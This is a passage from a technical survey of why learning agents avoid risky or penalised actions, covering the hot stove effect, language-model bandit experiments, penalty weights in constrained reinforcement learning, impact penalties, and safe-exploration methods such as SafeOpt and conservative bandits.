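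The cause was fast learning. After each visit, a bee moved its estimate of the nectar in that kind of flower about 80% of the way to the amount it had just found. One empty flower would cut an estimate from 0.5 to 0.1, after which the bee would mostly go elsewhere.

A simplified model of a bee shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose half the variable flowers are empty, and the bee remembers only its last visit to one. Nine times in ten, it picks whichever kind of flower currently seems better. A good memory lasts about two trials, because the bee keeps visiting and soon finds an empty flower. A bad memory lasts about 20 trials, because the bee rarely checks again. As a result, it chooses the variable flower on only 18% of trials. Niv and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the bee chooses, it picks the variable flower less than half the time for every positive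 learning rate. They also prove that it does so less often as the learning rate rises. A small wheeled robot with the same kind of controller also avoided the variable option.

Some evidence also comes from real animals. *The role of beginner's luck in learning to prefer risky patches* reports that chance differences in early success could explain why some house sparrows came to prefer variable food wells and others constant ones. Many of the birds learned to avoid variable wells that would have been profitable.

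In Denrell's 2007 theory, learners can become risk-seeking rather than cautious when the uncertain option has a negatively skewed distribution, such as frequent small gains and an occasional large loss. Most learners will not encounter a rare disaster in their early attempts, so the risky option will look better to them than it is. The hot stove effect is therefore poor protection against rare accidents, even though it can put a learner off options with frequent, harmless failures.

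### Distinguishing avoidance from risk aversion

The robot that gives up on the ledge is not risk-averse, and it would take the ledge if it had an accurate estimate of its chance of falling, which is only one in ten per crossing. A sufficiently risk-averse robot would take the long route even with an accurate estimate. An experimenter can tell the two apart by giving the robot the correct odds or making it cross often enough to learn them. The avoidance should then disappear if bad luck caused it and remain if risk aversion did.

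This also matters for measuring what a penalty does. Suppose the developer subtracts 30 points for each fall. The ledge then averages 36.3 points, still slightly better than the long route. But the robot needs nine successes, up from five, before a fall would leave the ledge's average above the long route's. The chance that its first fall makes it give up the ledge rises from 41% to 61%. Two-thirds of this avoidance would have happened without the penalty, but an observer who saw only the penalised robots might attribute all of it to the penalty.

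### What weakens the effect

Whether more data reduces the bias depends on when the learner collects it. In Denrell's model, starting with 20 draws instead of two would reduce the bias from −0.141 to about −0.025. Adding draws only after a good start would make the bias worse, up to a limit of −0.188, because unlucky learners would still stop after three draws, and the average error disappears only when they keep sampling too.

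Bayesian learning removes the bias on average, but most learners remain biased. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over the option's value and updates it correctly, so it gives less weight to small samples. Denrell proves that the average belief across such learners equals the average true value, however they choose their sample sizes. This is because a learner that could predict that new data would lower its estimate should have lowered it already.

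Most of these learners can still end up with estimates below the average. Denrell simulated options whose true means varied around 0 with a variance of 1, again with two first draws followed by either ten more or one more. When the variance of the payoffs around each true mean was 1, 53.4% of learners finished with a negative belief, and when it was 5, 57.7% did. The positive beliefs were based on more data and could be further from zero, so a minority of large positive beliefs balanced a majority of small negative ones. If the alternative is a certain payoff of 0, an agent that chooses the option with the higher estimate would avoid the uncertain option more than half the time.

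An algorithm that is forced to keep exploring can still learn to avoid risk. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, study ε-greedy, which usually takes the option with the best average so far but picks at random with a small probability ε. They let ε shrink towards zero, slowly enough that the algorithm keeps trying every option. When the algorithm chooses between a sure payoff of 0 and a gamble that pays +1 or −1 with equal probability, its chance of choosing the sure payoff approaches 100%.

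This happens because how often the algorithm gambles depends on the running total of the gamble's payoffs. While the total is positive, the algorithm gambles almost every round, so the total changes quickly and soon drops below zero. Once it is negative, the algorithm gambles only when it picks at random, so the total may stay negative for a very long time.

This result is consistent with Denrell's point that the bias of averages vanishes with enough samples. The gamble's estimated value approaches its true value of 0, but the sure option is worth exactly 0, so even a tiny underestimate makes the algorithm avoid the gamble.

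If the gamble were truly better, ε-greedy would eventually learn to prefer it, but Haupt and Narayanan found that the algorithm could keep avoiding a better risky option for a long time first. In their simulations, they set ε to 1/t in round t, so random exploration picks the gamble only about seven times in the first million rounds. They warn that a lender using such an algorithm could keep rejecting applicants from a group with more variable credit records, even if those applicants were more likely to repay.

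One proposed remedy gives more weight to payoffs from choices the algorithm was unlikely to make. Dividing each payoff by the square root of the choice's probability makes the algorithm risk-neutral between two options, if it explores enough. Dividing by the probability itself makes the estimates unbiased, but in a simulation it made the algorithm risk-seeking.

Another remedy is optimism, most simply through an *optimistic starting value*, an initial estimate high enough that the learner keeps trying an option despite some bad results. If the warehouse robot began with an imaginary record of five successful crossings, one early fall would no longer make it give up on the ledge. Its chance of ever giving up would drop from a little over half to about a quarter. The drawback is more failures where the ledge really is bad, because the clumsy robot would have to fall at least twice before giving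 up, instead of once.

The influence of a starting value fades as results accumulate. Haupt and Narayanan instead add a lasting bonus of ρ√(ln t / N) to each option's average, where t is the number of rounds, N is the number of times the learner has tried the option and ρ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus for an option grows until the learner tries that option again. A large enough ρ makes the algorithm risk-neutral among any number of equally good options, but a ρ of 0.02 was too small to do this.

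Information about untried options weakens the effect more directly, because the learner no longer has to choose an option to learn about it. The theory in *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* implies that people take more risks when they are shown what they would have earned from the option they rejected. Off-policy training can give an agent similar information from other agents' attempts.

### Evidence from deep learning agents and language models

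No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the hot stove effect directly in deep reinforcement learning or language-model agents. A direct test would assign good or bad early results at random, then compare agents shown only the results of their own choices with agents also shown the results of the option they didn't choose.

*Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained deep reinforcement learning agents to choose between certain and risky payoffs over 20 steps. The agent with a risk-neutral objective was still slightly risk-averse. The paper tentatively attributes this to the noisy exploration used in training, which is a different cause from giving up after bad luck.

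In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose repeatedly between two options, 100 times per task. In one task, the options were a sure 0 and a gamble that paid +1 nine times in ten and −10 otherwise. The models mostly avoided the gamble just after a loss of 10, but this reaction had almost disappeared one round later. Overall, they chose the gamble 74% to 90% of the time, although it lost slightly on average. But the models saw both payoffs after every choice, so a model that avoided the gamble could still see when its payoff was positive again. If they had seen only the payoff of the option they chose, the avoidance might have lasted much longer.

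In other experiments, which hide the payoff of the unchosen option, language models commit too early. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had a model repeatedly delegate arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 in 30 runs of 50 rounds each. The models tended to settle on one agent within the first few rounds and stay with it, and in many runs they chose the worse one. The hot stove effect would produce this pattern, but a fixed preference for one label could too. Horowitz and Plonsky noticed that GPT models somewhat favoured whichever option came first.

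More random output may not solve this. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that raising the temperature mainly changed the models' surface behaviour and left their underlying strategy rigid. The evidence on instructions is mixed. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models often committed early to worse options when the prompt did not tell them to explore, and suggests that they need direct instruction. But when Choi and colleagues told models to balance exploration with exploitation, the models often did worse than they would have by picking partners at random.

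Reinforcement learning can make models more likely to abandon the best option early. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models on repeated choices among several uncertain options and counted how often they stopped choosing the best one for the rest of a 300-round episode. The trained models lost less reward overall than the original model but abandoned the best option more often.

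## Penalties and constraints in simulated control tasks

The hot stove effect depends on a mistaken estimate, but a penalty can also keep an agent with accurate estimates away from an action it is still bad at, even if the action would become worthwhile with practice. Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots, cars and grid worlds, where researchers can let an agent fail thousands of times and vary the penalty freely.

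### Limits and prices

Researchers usually express a safety limit as a *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The constrained version adds a cost, such as 1 for every collision, and a limit on the total cost. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, give the standard definition, in which the agent must find the policy π that

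maximises J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

J(π) is the policy's average return, J_C(π) is its average total cost per rollout, and d is the limit. Both averages usually discount later steps.

The *Lagrangian method* turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called the Lagrange multiplier. Training changes the policy to increase J(π) − λJ_C(π), and it also keeps updating the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d)),

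where α is a step size. The weight rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint. With a fixed penalty, the developer sets the price of an accident and gets however many accidents are worth that price to the agent. With a constraint, the developer sets an acceptable number of accidents and the training procedure searches for the price.

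A limit on average cost is looser than the same limit on every rollout. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, by Jiang, Mai and colleagues, gives an example with three routes and a cost limit of 4. Two of the routes earn 8 points at a cost of 5, and the third earns 3 points at a cost of 3. If every rollout must respect the limit, the agent can use only the third route and earns 3. If only the average must respect it, the agent can take an 8-point route half the time and the third route the other half, earning 5.5 on average. Under a fixed penalty per unit of cost, the agent would always take an 8-point route if the penalty were below 2.5 points and never take one if it were above 2.5, so it would not learn this mixture.

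### The penalty trap

Suppose an agent earns 4 points for taking a safe route. If it takes a shortcut, it earns 10 points if it succeeds and loses λ points if it fails. An agent that fails with probability p averages 10(1 − p) − λp points on the shortcut, which is more than 4 only if λ is below 6/p − 10.

| Chance of failure | The shortcut is better if λ is below |
|---|---|
| 50% (novice) | 2 |
| 30% | 10 |
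| 20% | 20 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 2% (expert) | 290 |

The novice prefers the shortcut only if the penalty for failure is below 2 points, while the expert prefers it at any penalty below 290. A penalty between those values prevents the practice that would make the shortcut worthwhile. With λ at 20, each attempt by a novice earns 9 points less than the safe route, so the agent gives up the shortcut and never learns the skill that would earn it an extra 5.4 points per trip.

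A constraint can be less restrictive than a fixed penalty here. If the limit is 0.05 failures per rollout, the novice can take the shortcut on 10% of its rollouts, and an expert can take it every time. Holding the novice at 10% would require the weight to settle at 2, where the two routes are equally good.

In practice the penalty weight tends to overshoot. If the novice starts by always taking the shortcut, its failures exceed the limit by 0.45 per rollout and the weight rises quickly. Once the novice gives up the shortcut, its failures are only 0.05 below the limit, so the weight falls nine times more slowly than it rose. By the time the weight is low again, the novice may have almost stopped trying the shortcut. If the limit is zero, the weight can never fall.

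Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced such oscillations to the update rule, which responds only to accumulated violations. They added terms that respond to the current violation and to how fast it is changing, and reported better results on Safety Gym, a benchmark of simulated robots that must avoid hazards. However, *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between this method and an ordinary Lagrangian one, even after considerable tuning.

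According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), agents may violate the constraint during learning if the starting weight is too small and learn too slowly if it is too large. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) concludes that the method may not suit problems where safety during training is crucial, because the weight at any moment may still allow an unsafe policy.

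No single penalty weight works across tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of eight fixed weights, from 0.3 to 1,000, on agents that learn a new task from a record of their earlier attempts, without retraining. The average return stayed above 75% of its unpenalised level up to a weight of 1 in a grid world with a hidden goal, 10 for a car-like robot and a simulated runner, and 30 for two other robots. Using a weight of 30 in the grid world would therefore lose more than a quarter of the return. When the weight was adjustable, its average peaked early, at between a quarter and a half of the maximum allowed, and then declined slowly.

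### Agents that stop moving

*Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) reports an extreme case of avoidance in a small grid world called RiverGrid. The agent has to cross at least five squares of cold river to reach its goal but may spend at most five steps in the river, so one wasted step in the water breaks the limit. An agent that is still wandering has usually not found the goal, so it has no reward to offset the violation.

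The researchers trained agents with two standard algorithms. PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with an adjustable weight on cost, and constrained policy optimization (CPO) chooses each update so that the predicted average cost stays within the limit. With both, the agent ended up staying on its starting square. When they began with a looser limit and gradually tightened it to five, both algorithms found the crossing. The map, algorithms and final limit were the same, so this is good evidence that the strict limit early in training caused the failure.

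Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, found similar paralysis in a simulated robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom. The hand has to turn a pen to a target orientation, and dropping the pen counts as a failure. They trained it using CPO with progressively lower limits on drops. Drops decreased, but so did performance, and at a limit of 0.01 drops per attempt the hand learned not to move. Their main experiments used a limit of 0.1.

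Another of their experiments used the island world described earlier, in which a robot must stay out of the water. They made four layouts so that the agent could not memorise a route. Entering the water ended the attempt with a penalty, and only reaching the goal earned a reward. The agent was a deep Q-network, which learns an estimated value for each action in each state. It soon gave low values to actions everywhere on the island. It had no action for standing still, so it moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the attempt timed out after 100 steps.

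A second agent also received its distance from the nearest water. This agent learned that only squares near the water were risky, explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal. The first agent's estimates were too low even for a beginner, so its avoidance resembles the hot stove effect as well as the penalty trap. Mani and colleagues varied the agent's information and kept the penalty the same, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the avoidance the penalty caused.

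Strict limits do not always have this effect. *Saute RL* describes a method that tells the agent how much of its cost allowance remains. On a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, it reduced the average safety cost during training from 19.88 to 0.22, while the task score fell only from 2.96 to 2.81. The method did less well when Mani and colleagues tried it on their own tasks. When a simulated robot had to navigate to goals, the method incurred less cost than CPO but scored 3.63, compared with 6.25 for CPO. On a driving task, it incurred more than three times the total cost of the other methods. Mani and colleagues suggest that the remaining allowance is uninformative when a single accident uses it up.

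Results also depend on the task in broader benchmarks. In *GUARD* (2023), Lagrangian methods were the safest overall but had trouble earning reward with robot arms. Methods based on CPO earned nearly as much reward as unconstrained training but were less safe, particularly on complex tasks. *HASARD* (2025) extended these tests to agents that see through a camera, using six 3D video-game environments with three levels of difficulty. It reports important shortcomings in how six popular methods balanced performance against safety.

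### Ways out of the trap

The penalty trap needs four conditions:

1. The agent learns only from its own attempts.
2. It fails often at first.
3. The penalty for those failures outweighs what the shortcut gains.
4. The agent almost stops trying the shortcut before its skill improves.

An agent escapes if any one of these is false, so each suggests a remedy.

An agent can acquire some skill from demonstrations or from stored data on its own earlier attempts. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) combines learning from reward with imitation, using an adjustable weight on imitation. Early in training the weight rose above 1, so the robot learned mostly by imitation. As its behaviour came closer to the examples, the weight settled at about 0.3 and reward mattered more. In the shortcut example, demonstrations that reduced the failure rate from 50% to 20% would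 raise the tolerable penalty from 2 to 20.

An agent can also learn from stored data where the danger is. In their main method, Mani and colleagues train a separate network on the agent's past experience to predict how many steps away the next failure is. The network outputs a set of probabilities, for example a high chance of failure within the next few steps, which the policy receives along with its normal observations. This gives the agent a learned version of the distance to water that had helped on the island, without adding a new restriction.

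The table gives the results of adding these predictions to CPO, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Performance, CPO alone | Performance, with predictions | Harm, CPO alone | Harm, with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | return 4,154 | return 7,176 | 6,667 drops | 4,797 drops |
| Driving in traffic | 9% success | 47% success | total cost 2,715 | total cost 1,997 |
| Navigating to a goal | return 6.25 | return 11.63 | cost 1.61 per 100 steps | cost 1.49 per 100 steps |

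Performance and safety improved together on all three tasks, but results varied widely between runs (the driving success rate was 47% plus or minus 34 points). Predictions trained only on the current policy's rollouts also helped, but less than predictions trained on data from many earlier policies, which supports the idea that learning only from recent attempts is part of the problem. The method misses dangers that are unavoidable but many steps away. For example, the network will rate the entrance to a long one-way track as safe even if the track leads to a hazard.

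**Easier practice.** An agent can also practise where it fails less often. A robot could learn on a wide ledge before moving to a narrow one, and would then fail less often when it first faced the penalty. Shperberg and colleagues mention earlier work in which a teacher returns the agent to a safe state when it is in danger. Mani and colleagues tested a related idea by taking a policy trained to press buttons and training it to navigate to a goal among similar hazards. It learned faster than a policy trained from scratch, and faster still when the researchers also transferred the network that predicts failures. The practice task was related to the target task but not easier, so the result supports only the more general idea that prior skill helps.

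A developer can start with a small penalty and increase it as the agent improves. In the shortcut example, a penalty of 1 would keep a novice agent practising the shortcut. The developer could raise it to 15 once the failure rate had fallen to 20%, and to 100 once it had fallen to 5%, without making the shortcut worse than the safe route. With a penalty of 100 from the start, the agent would have stopped practising the shortcut immediately.

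Shperberg and colleagues start training with a loose cost limit and tighten it over time. They compare this to training rescue workers who will have only three minutes in freezing water but can practise for 15 minutes in warmer water. Their simplest schedule lowers the limit in a straight line from its training value to its final value. A more elaborate one keeps the limit fixed until the agent's average reward and cost have each changed by less than 10% between two consecutive periods. The procedure then tightens the limit if the agent is within it, or adds random noise to the agent's actions if the agent is stuck above it.

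They tested the schedules on three crowded Safety Gym tasks, in which a car-like robot pushes a box, drives to a goal or presses buttons. Each run lasted 10 million steps, with relaxed limits for the first 95% and the full limit for the rest. They made five runs per combination. Compared with PPO-Lagrangian under the strict limit throughout, the straight-line schedule raised the final return by 20% to 600%, depending on the task, and the adaptive schedule raised it by 40% to 900%. The gains over CPO were smaller, at 5% to 60% for the straight-line schedule and 15% to 80% for the adaptive one. The largest percentages probably reflect very low starting returns.

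With or without a schedule, PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the final limit and CPO often exceeded it, so CPO's higher returns are not evidence of better safe policies. All the schedules also led to more violations during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be elsewhere. For CPO, Shperberg and colleagues prove an upper bound on total violations during training. If the limit falls in a straight line from 50 to 25, the part of the bound that comes from the limit is 37.5 per episode, 50% more than under a constant limit of 25.

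Relaxing the limit early in training can also teach an agent unsafe behaviour that it keeps after the limit tightens. In a second RiverGrid map, the agent may step on only one river square, but it can reach the goal by walking round the water. Both algorithms found this path when they trained under the strict limit from the start. With any of the three fixed schedules, they learned to cross the river while it was allowed and were still breaking the limit at the end of training. Training with the adaptive schedule did produce the safe path.

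Several methods adjust the penalty by other rules. A Lagrangian penalty applies to every unit of cost, but Jiang and colleagues penalise only rollouts that exceed the cost limit. To avoid excessive caution, they also cut the penalty weight by 5% whenever the highest total cost in recent episodes is within the limit.

In 2025, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a penalty that changes smoothly as the agent approaches its limit. If x is the amount by which the estimated cost exceeds the limit, the penalty is proportional to x when x is positive and to

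α(e^(x/α) − 1)

when it is negative. A negative penalty is a reward, so the agent gains by staying below the limit, but the gain levels off at α. With α at 0.5, being one unit below the limit earns about 0.43 and being two units below earns about 0.49. Without this levelling-off, the agent could keep gaining by becoming more cautious, and might neglect its task. On tests with simulated running and swimming robots, they report higher returns than other methods that stayed within the limit. Two competing methods earned more on some robots, but exceeded it.

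A developer can also give the agent a bonus for continuing to try the shortcut. With a penalty of 20, a novice would need a bonus of at least 9 points per attempt to keep trying, and half of those attempts would fail. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) instead trains a policy to visit as wide a range of states as possible while respecting a constraint. In a test with a pole mounted on a moving cart, the policy learned to keep the constrained quantity just below its threshold so that it could accelerate faster. Rewarding exploration gives an agent a reason to approach a limit that it might stay well within if it were rewarded only for the task.

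More exploration can be harmful if it is not directed. Mani and colleagues periodically reset their island agent, which is a known way to stop early experience from dominating later learning. The agent failed far more often, and its performance did not improve significantly.

### Impact penalties and doing nothing

The penalties described so far apply to events the developer listed in advance, such as falls and collisions. An *impact penalty*, or side-effect penalty, instead lowers the agent's reward when it changes its surroundings in ways the task does not require. It is meant to cover damage that nobody thought to list. But the agent can always avoid this penalty by doing nothing.

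Suppose a task is worth 10 points, and the agent loses λ points for each object it disturbs. A beginner disturbs 20 objects while completing the task, and a skilled agent disturbs 4. Doing nothing is better for the beginner if λ is above 0.5, but better for the skilled agent only if λ is above 2.5. Between these values, inaction is another case of the penalty trap, and practice would help. Above 2.5, doing nothing is the best policy under the stated reward, so more exploration would not change it.

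SafeLife is a set of grid worlds, based on Conway's Game of Life, for testing side effects. Its cells form patterns that grow, move or die out, and the agent can disrupt them by accident. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained with a range of impact penalties on three tasks. On the hardest task, in which agents add new cells to marked squares, it rates each agent by

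75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects.

If reward and side effects run from 0 to 1, an agent that earns full reward instantly gets 100 points, and side effects of 0.5 cancel all of them. Every agent scored below zero, so each did worse than an agent that takes no action. Some agents earned fairly high rewards and others caused few side effects, but none did both.

The second task was to remove existing patterns. Below a penalty weight of about 0.35, changing the weight made little difference to performance or safety. Above that, performance dropped quickly, but side effects fell to nearly zero only after the agent had stopped doing its task. In between, both performance and safety were poor, and no weight gave a good compromise. The sweep does not show whether the inactive agents were stuck with a poor policy or had found the best one for such a heavy penalty. One test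 would be to train a careful agent under a light penalty, then raise the penalty and see whether it keeps working.

On the third task, navigating to an exit, the agents did not learn to behave safely under any penalty. To do so, they needed to learn that green patterns were fragile and that yellow ones soon recovered from any disturbance, but they never reliably learned to go through the yellow. Heavier penalties reduced the damage, though it remained substantial.

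The Weights & Biases page also reports that agents new to the first task often created a pattern and then accidentally destroyed it. If the later loss counts as much as the earlier gain, the attempt earns no net reward. The experimenters therefore used a discount factor of 0.97, which makes a loss 30 steps later count for only about 40% as much. This gave the agents a reason to create patterns before they could preserve them.

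### Restrictions that speed up learning

Removing actions that will never become worthwhile, however much the agent practises, makes the search easier. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and at each step the agent has one correct action and three that end the attempt in failure. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the developer blocks two of the three actions that cause failure at every step, the agent succeeds about once in a thousand.

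In an early demonstration, Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) trained a separate network to recognise which actions are acceptable in each position (*Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*). When the policy proposes an unacceptable action, the system carries out the closest acceptable one.

In their first experiment, the agent had to reach a target in a small maze, earning 10 points for success and losing 10 for hitting the outer edge or a hole. The researchers recorded 500 trajectories by a human player as good examples. They collected bad examples by sampling moves that, from the same positions, would have ended in failure. The agent with the learned limits avoided most collisions, so it earned more than an unrestricted agent from the start of training. It also finished with a higher reward.

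Some of this advantage may have come from the human player's knowledge of the route. The researchers also counted the reverse of each move the player made as a bad example. Those reversed moves were not fatal, but ruling them out gives the agent information about which direction to go. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of removing fatal actions.

A penalty can also increase exploration if it discourages wasted attempts. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares two language-model agents trained to act in games. Both started from the same model and used identical settings, except that one had an additional penalty equal to one-fortieth of the reward for success. Over 100 training steps, the agent with the penalty learned more quickly to avoid seeing the same things repeatedly, and it visited a substantially larger part of the state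 space. An agent that stops repeating failed actions, which teach it nothing, has more attempts left for new ones. There was only one agent of each kind, so chance could account for some of the difference.

These restrictions help only if they rule out the right actions, and a system that learns its limits from experience will get many of them wrong at first. Pham and colleagues had this problem when they extended their method to work without human examples. A second policy practised recovering from doubtful positions, and the system labelled an action as fatal if repeated attempts at recovery failed. Early in training it had few labelled examples, so its limits were inaccurate. The researchers found it worked well to enforce the limits only some of the time, with a probability equal to the share of known examples that the limits classified correctly. The agent explored almost freely while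 the limits were unreliable and was restricted more as they improved.

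## What can be learned without ever risking harm

In most of these simulated tasks, agents were allowed to fail while they learned, or only had to keep their average cost below a limit. An agent that starts with no knowledge cannot meet the stricter requirement of being safe at every step of learning, including the first. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* that if an agent's only safety information is a signal that it has just failed, it must fail a few times to learn what causes failure. Methods that promise greater safety rely on the agent knowing something beforehand, and what it knows limits how far it can explore.

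### Expanding a safe set

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced an algorithm called SafeOpt for problems such as choosing electrical stimulation for a patient with a spinal injury, where a bad setting is painful. SafeOpt starts from at least one setting that is known to be safe. It also needs a *Lipschitz constant* L, a bound on how much the outcome can change per unit of distance between settings. If the outcome at x is at least ℓ(x), and outcomes must stay at or above a threshold h, SafeOpt certifies every setting x′ for which

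ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance. Testing the certified settings gives better values of ℓ, which may certify further settings.

Suppose the settings lie on a line, and call the outcome minus the threshold the *safety margin*. The margin is 2 at position 0 and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. It can't reach zero before position 2, so the agent can certify every point up to there as safe. Suppose the true margin stays at 2 as far as position 1, then falls steadily to zero at position 3. If the agent tests position 1, it finds a margin of 2 and can certify every point up to position 3. The margin there is zero, so testing position 3 doesn't let the agent certify anything further.

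If the margin is negative between 3 and 4, the agent will never reach a safe, better region beyond 4, however long it learns. It can't jump the gap, because a margin large enough to certify position 4.5 from the left would also certify 3.5, which is unsafe. Further tests only make its estimates for the points up to 3 more precise. The agent would also stop at 3 if the margin touched zero there and rose again, since its tests would give the same results. A second known safe point beyond 4 would let the agent explore that region, and with two-dimensional settings there might be a safe path around the gap.

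Noise shrinks the reachable region a little more. If the agent can measure outcomes only to within 0.1, it has to stop at 2.9. Sui and colleagues compare SafeOpt with the best setting inside the reachable region, because no algorithm with the same accuracy could certify a setting outside it as safe.

SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the outcome of every setting, including untested ones, and gives a range of uncertainty for each estimate. From the certified settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, it tests the one whose outcome is most uncertain. Sui and colleagues prove that, with a high probability chosen in advance, every tested setting is safe and the algorithm gets close to the best reachable setting after a finite number of tests. The proof assumes a correct Lipschitz constant, a known bound on the complexity of the outcome function,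 and bounded noise. The safety guarantee applies to a setting's average outcome, so a single noisy outcome could still fall below the threshold.

In a test on 100 random functions, SafeOpt did better on average than a simpler algorithm that always tested whichever setting certified as safe could have the highest outcome. The simpler algorithm sometimes skipped mediocre settings at the edge of the safe set, although testing them would have shown that better settings were also safe. An algorithm with no safety restriction found better outcomes than the best one that could be reached safely, but some of its tests were unsafe.

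The restriction also made behaviour less varied in a test on recorded film ratings, where a recommendation was unsafe if the user rated the film below the average of all ratings. Starting from *Return of the Jedi*, which one user had given a top rating, SafeOpt recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*. The user had rated all four above the threshold. The unrestricted algorithm recommended a more diverse set, but the user had rated its fourth choice, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, below the threshold.

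The guarantee can fail if the assumed Lipschitz constant is too low. If the agent on the line assumed that the margin changes by at most 0.5 per unit, it would immediately certify everything up to position 4, including the unsafe stretch. If it assumed 2, it would stay safe but advance more slowly, and with settings spaced 0.5 apart it would stop at 2.5. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some popular variants of SafeOpt calculate the safe set without the Lipschitz bound. They rely on the Gaussian process alone, so their safety depends entirely on whether its assumptions fit the real system.

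### Paying for exploration with past earnings

Some harms are only poor scores, which later successes can offset. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) considers a company that wants to try new strategies while keeping its revenue above a baseline at all times. A *bandit* is a repeated choice among options with unknown rewards. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) studies a version in which the agent's total reward may never fall more than a fraction α below what the baseline strategy would have earned.

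Suppose the baseline earns 1 point per round, α is 0.1, and a new option might earn nothing. After nine rounds of the baseline, the agent can try the new option once, because even a complete failure leaves it with 9 points after ten rounds, exactly 90% of the baseline's total. With α at 0.01, it can try the option once in a hundred rounds. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) describes playing the baseline first as building up a budget.

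The constraint adds regret, or lost reward. Suppose the new option actually earns 1.2 points, and the agent needs 50 tries to be sure that it beats the baseline. If the agent counts each try as worth nothing until then, it spends 450 rounds on the baseline and loses 90 points compared with an agent that made the 50 tries straight away. With α at 0.01, it loses 990 points. Once the agent is sure, the loss stops growing. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* proves a similar result for rewards that depend linearly on known features, with an upper bound on the extra regret that does not grow with the number of rounds.

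Wu and colleagues show that their algorithm is almost optimal when payoffs are random. The constraint appears to cause larger losses when an adversary chooses the payoffs, at least for the algorithm they considered. So under this kind of constraint, a good baseline delays learning but need not prevent the agent from finding a better option.

The result depends on the agent being able to make up its losses. A robot could earn so many points that its total would still satisfy the constraint at the moment it made a jump that destroyed it. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) describes requiring each individual action to be safe as a much stronger condition. Actions that change the agent's situation create another difficulty. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that an agent that leaves the baseline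 policy may reach a state where even returning to that policy doesn't restore good performance.

### Being able to return

Many exploration algorithms assume *ergodicity*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can eventually undo any mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which can't recover from a crash. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) therefore define an agent as safe if, when recalled at a random time, it can get home with at least a chosen probability.

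They show why several simpler definitions of safety fail. A list of safe and unsafe actions is not enough, because the same action can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one. For example, if each crossing of a ledge has a 2% chance of destroying a robot, the robot has a 90% chance of surviving five crossings but only a 13% chance of surviving a hundred.

It is also not enough for a way back to exist. If one of two passages leads home and the other into a pit, a robot that doesn't know which is which will get home only half the time.

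Averaging over the possible worlds can also mislead. Suppose a door opens either on every push or never, and both are equally likely. In the averaged model, each push works half the time, so ten pushes open the door with a probability of 99.9%, although the real chance is 50%.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy meets their definition of safety is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. They instead use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. It still guarantees safety but may rule out some safe exploration. The definition also rules out harmless one-way steps, such as entering a better warehouse through a door that locks behind the robot.

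Requiring an agent to keep a safe way back can increase exploration, because a stranded agent stops learning about new places. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested this with a simulated rover on a 120-by-70-metre area of Martian terrain. A rover that considered both safety and the ability to return explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. A rover that did not ensure it could return soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) proves that an agent can explore the whole region from which it can return, up to a small tolerance, in finite time. The more efficient version of its method assumes a Lipschitz bound, as SafeOpt does.

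### Why a fully general learner meets every trap

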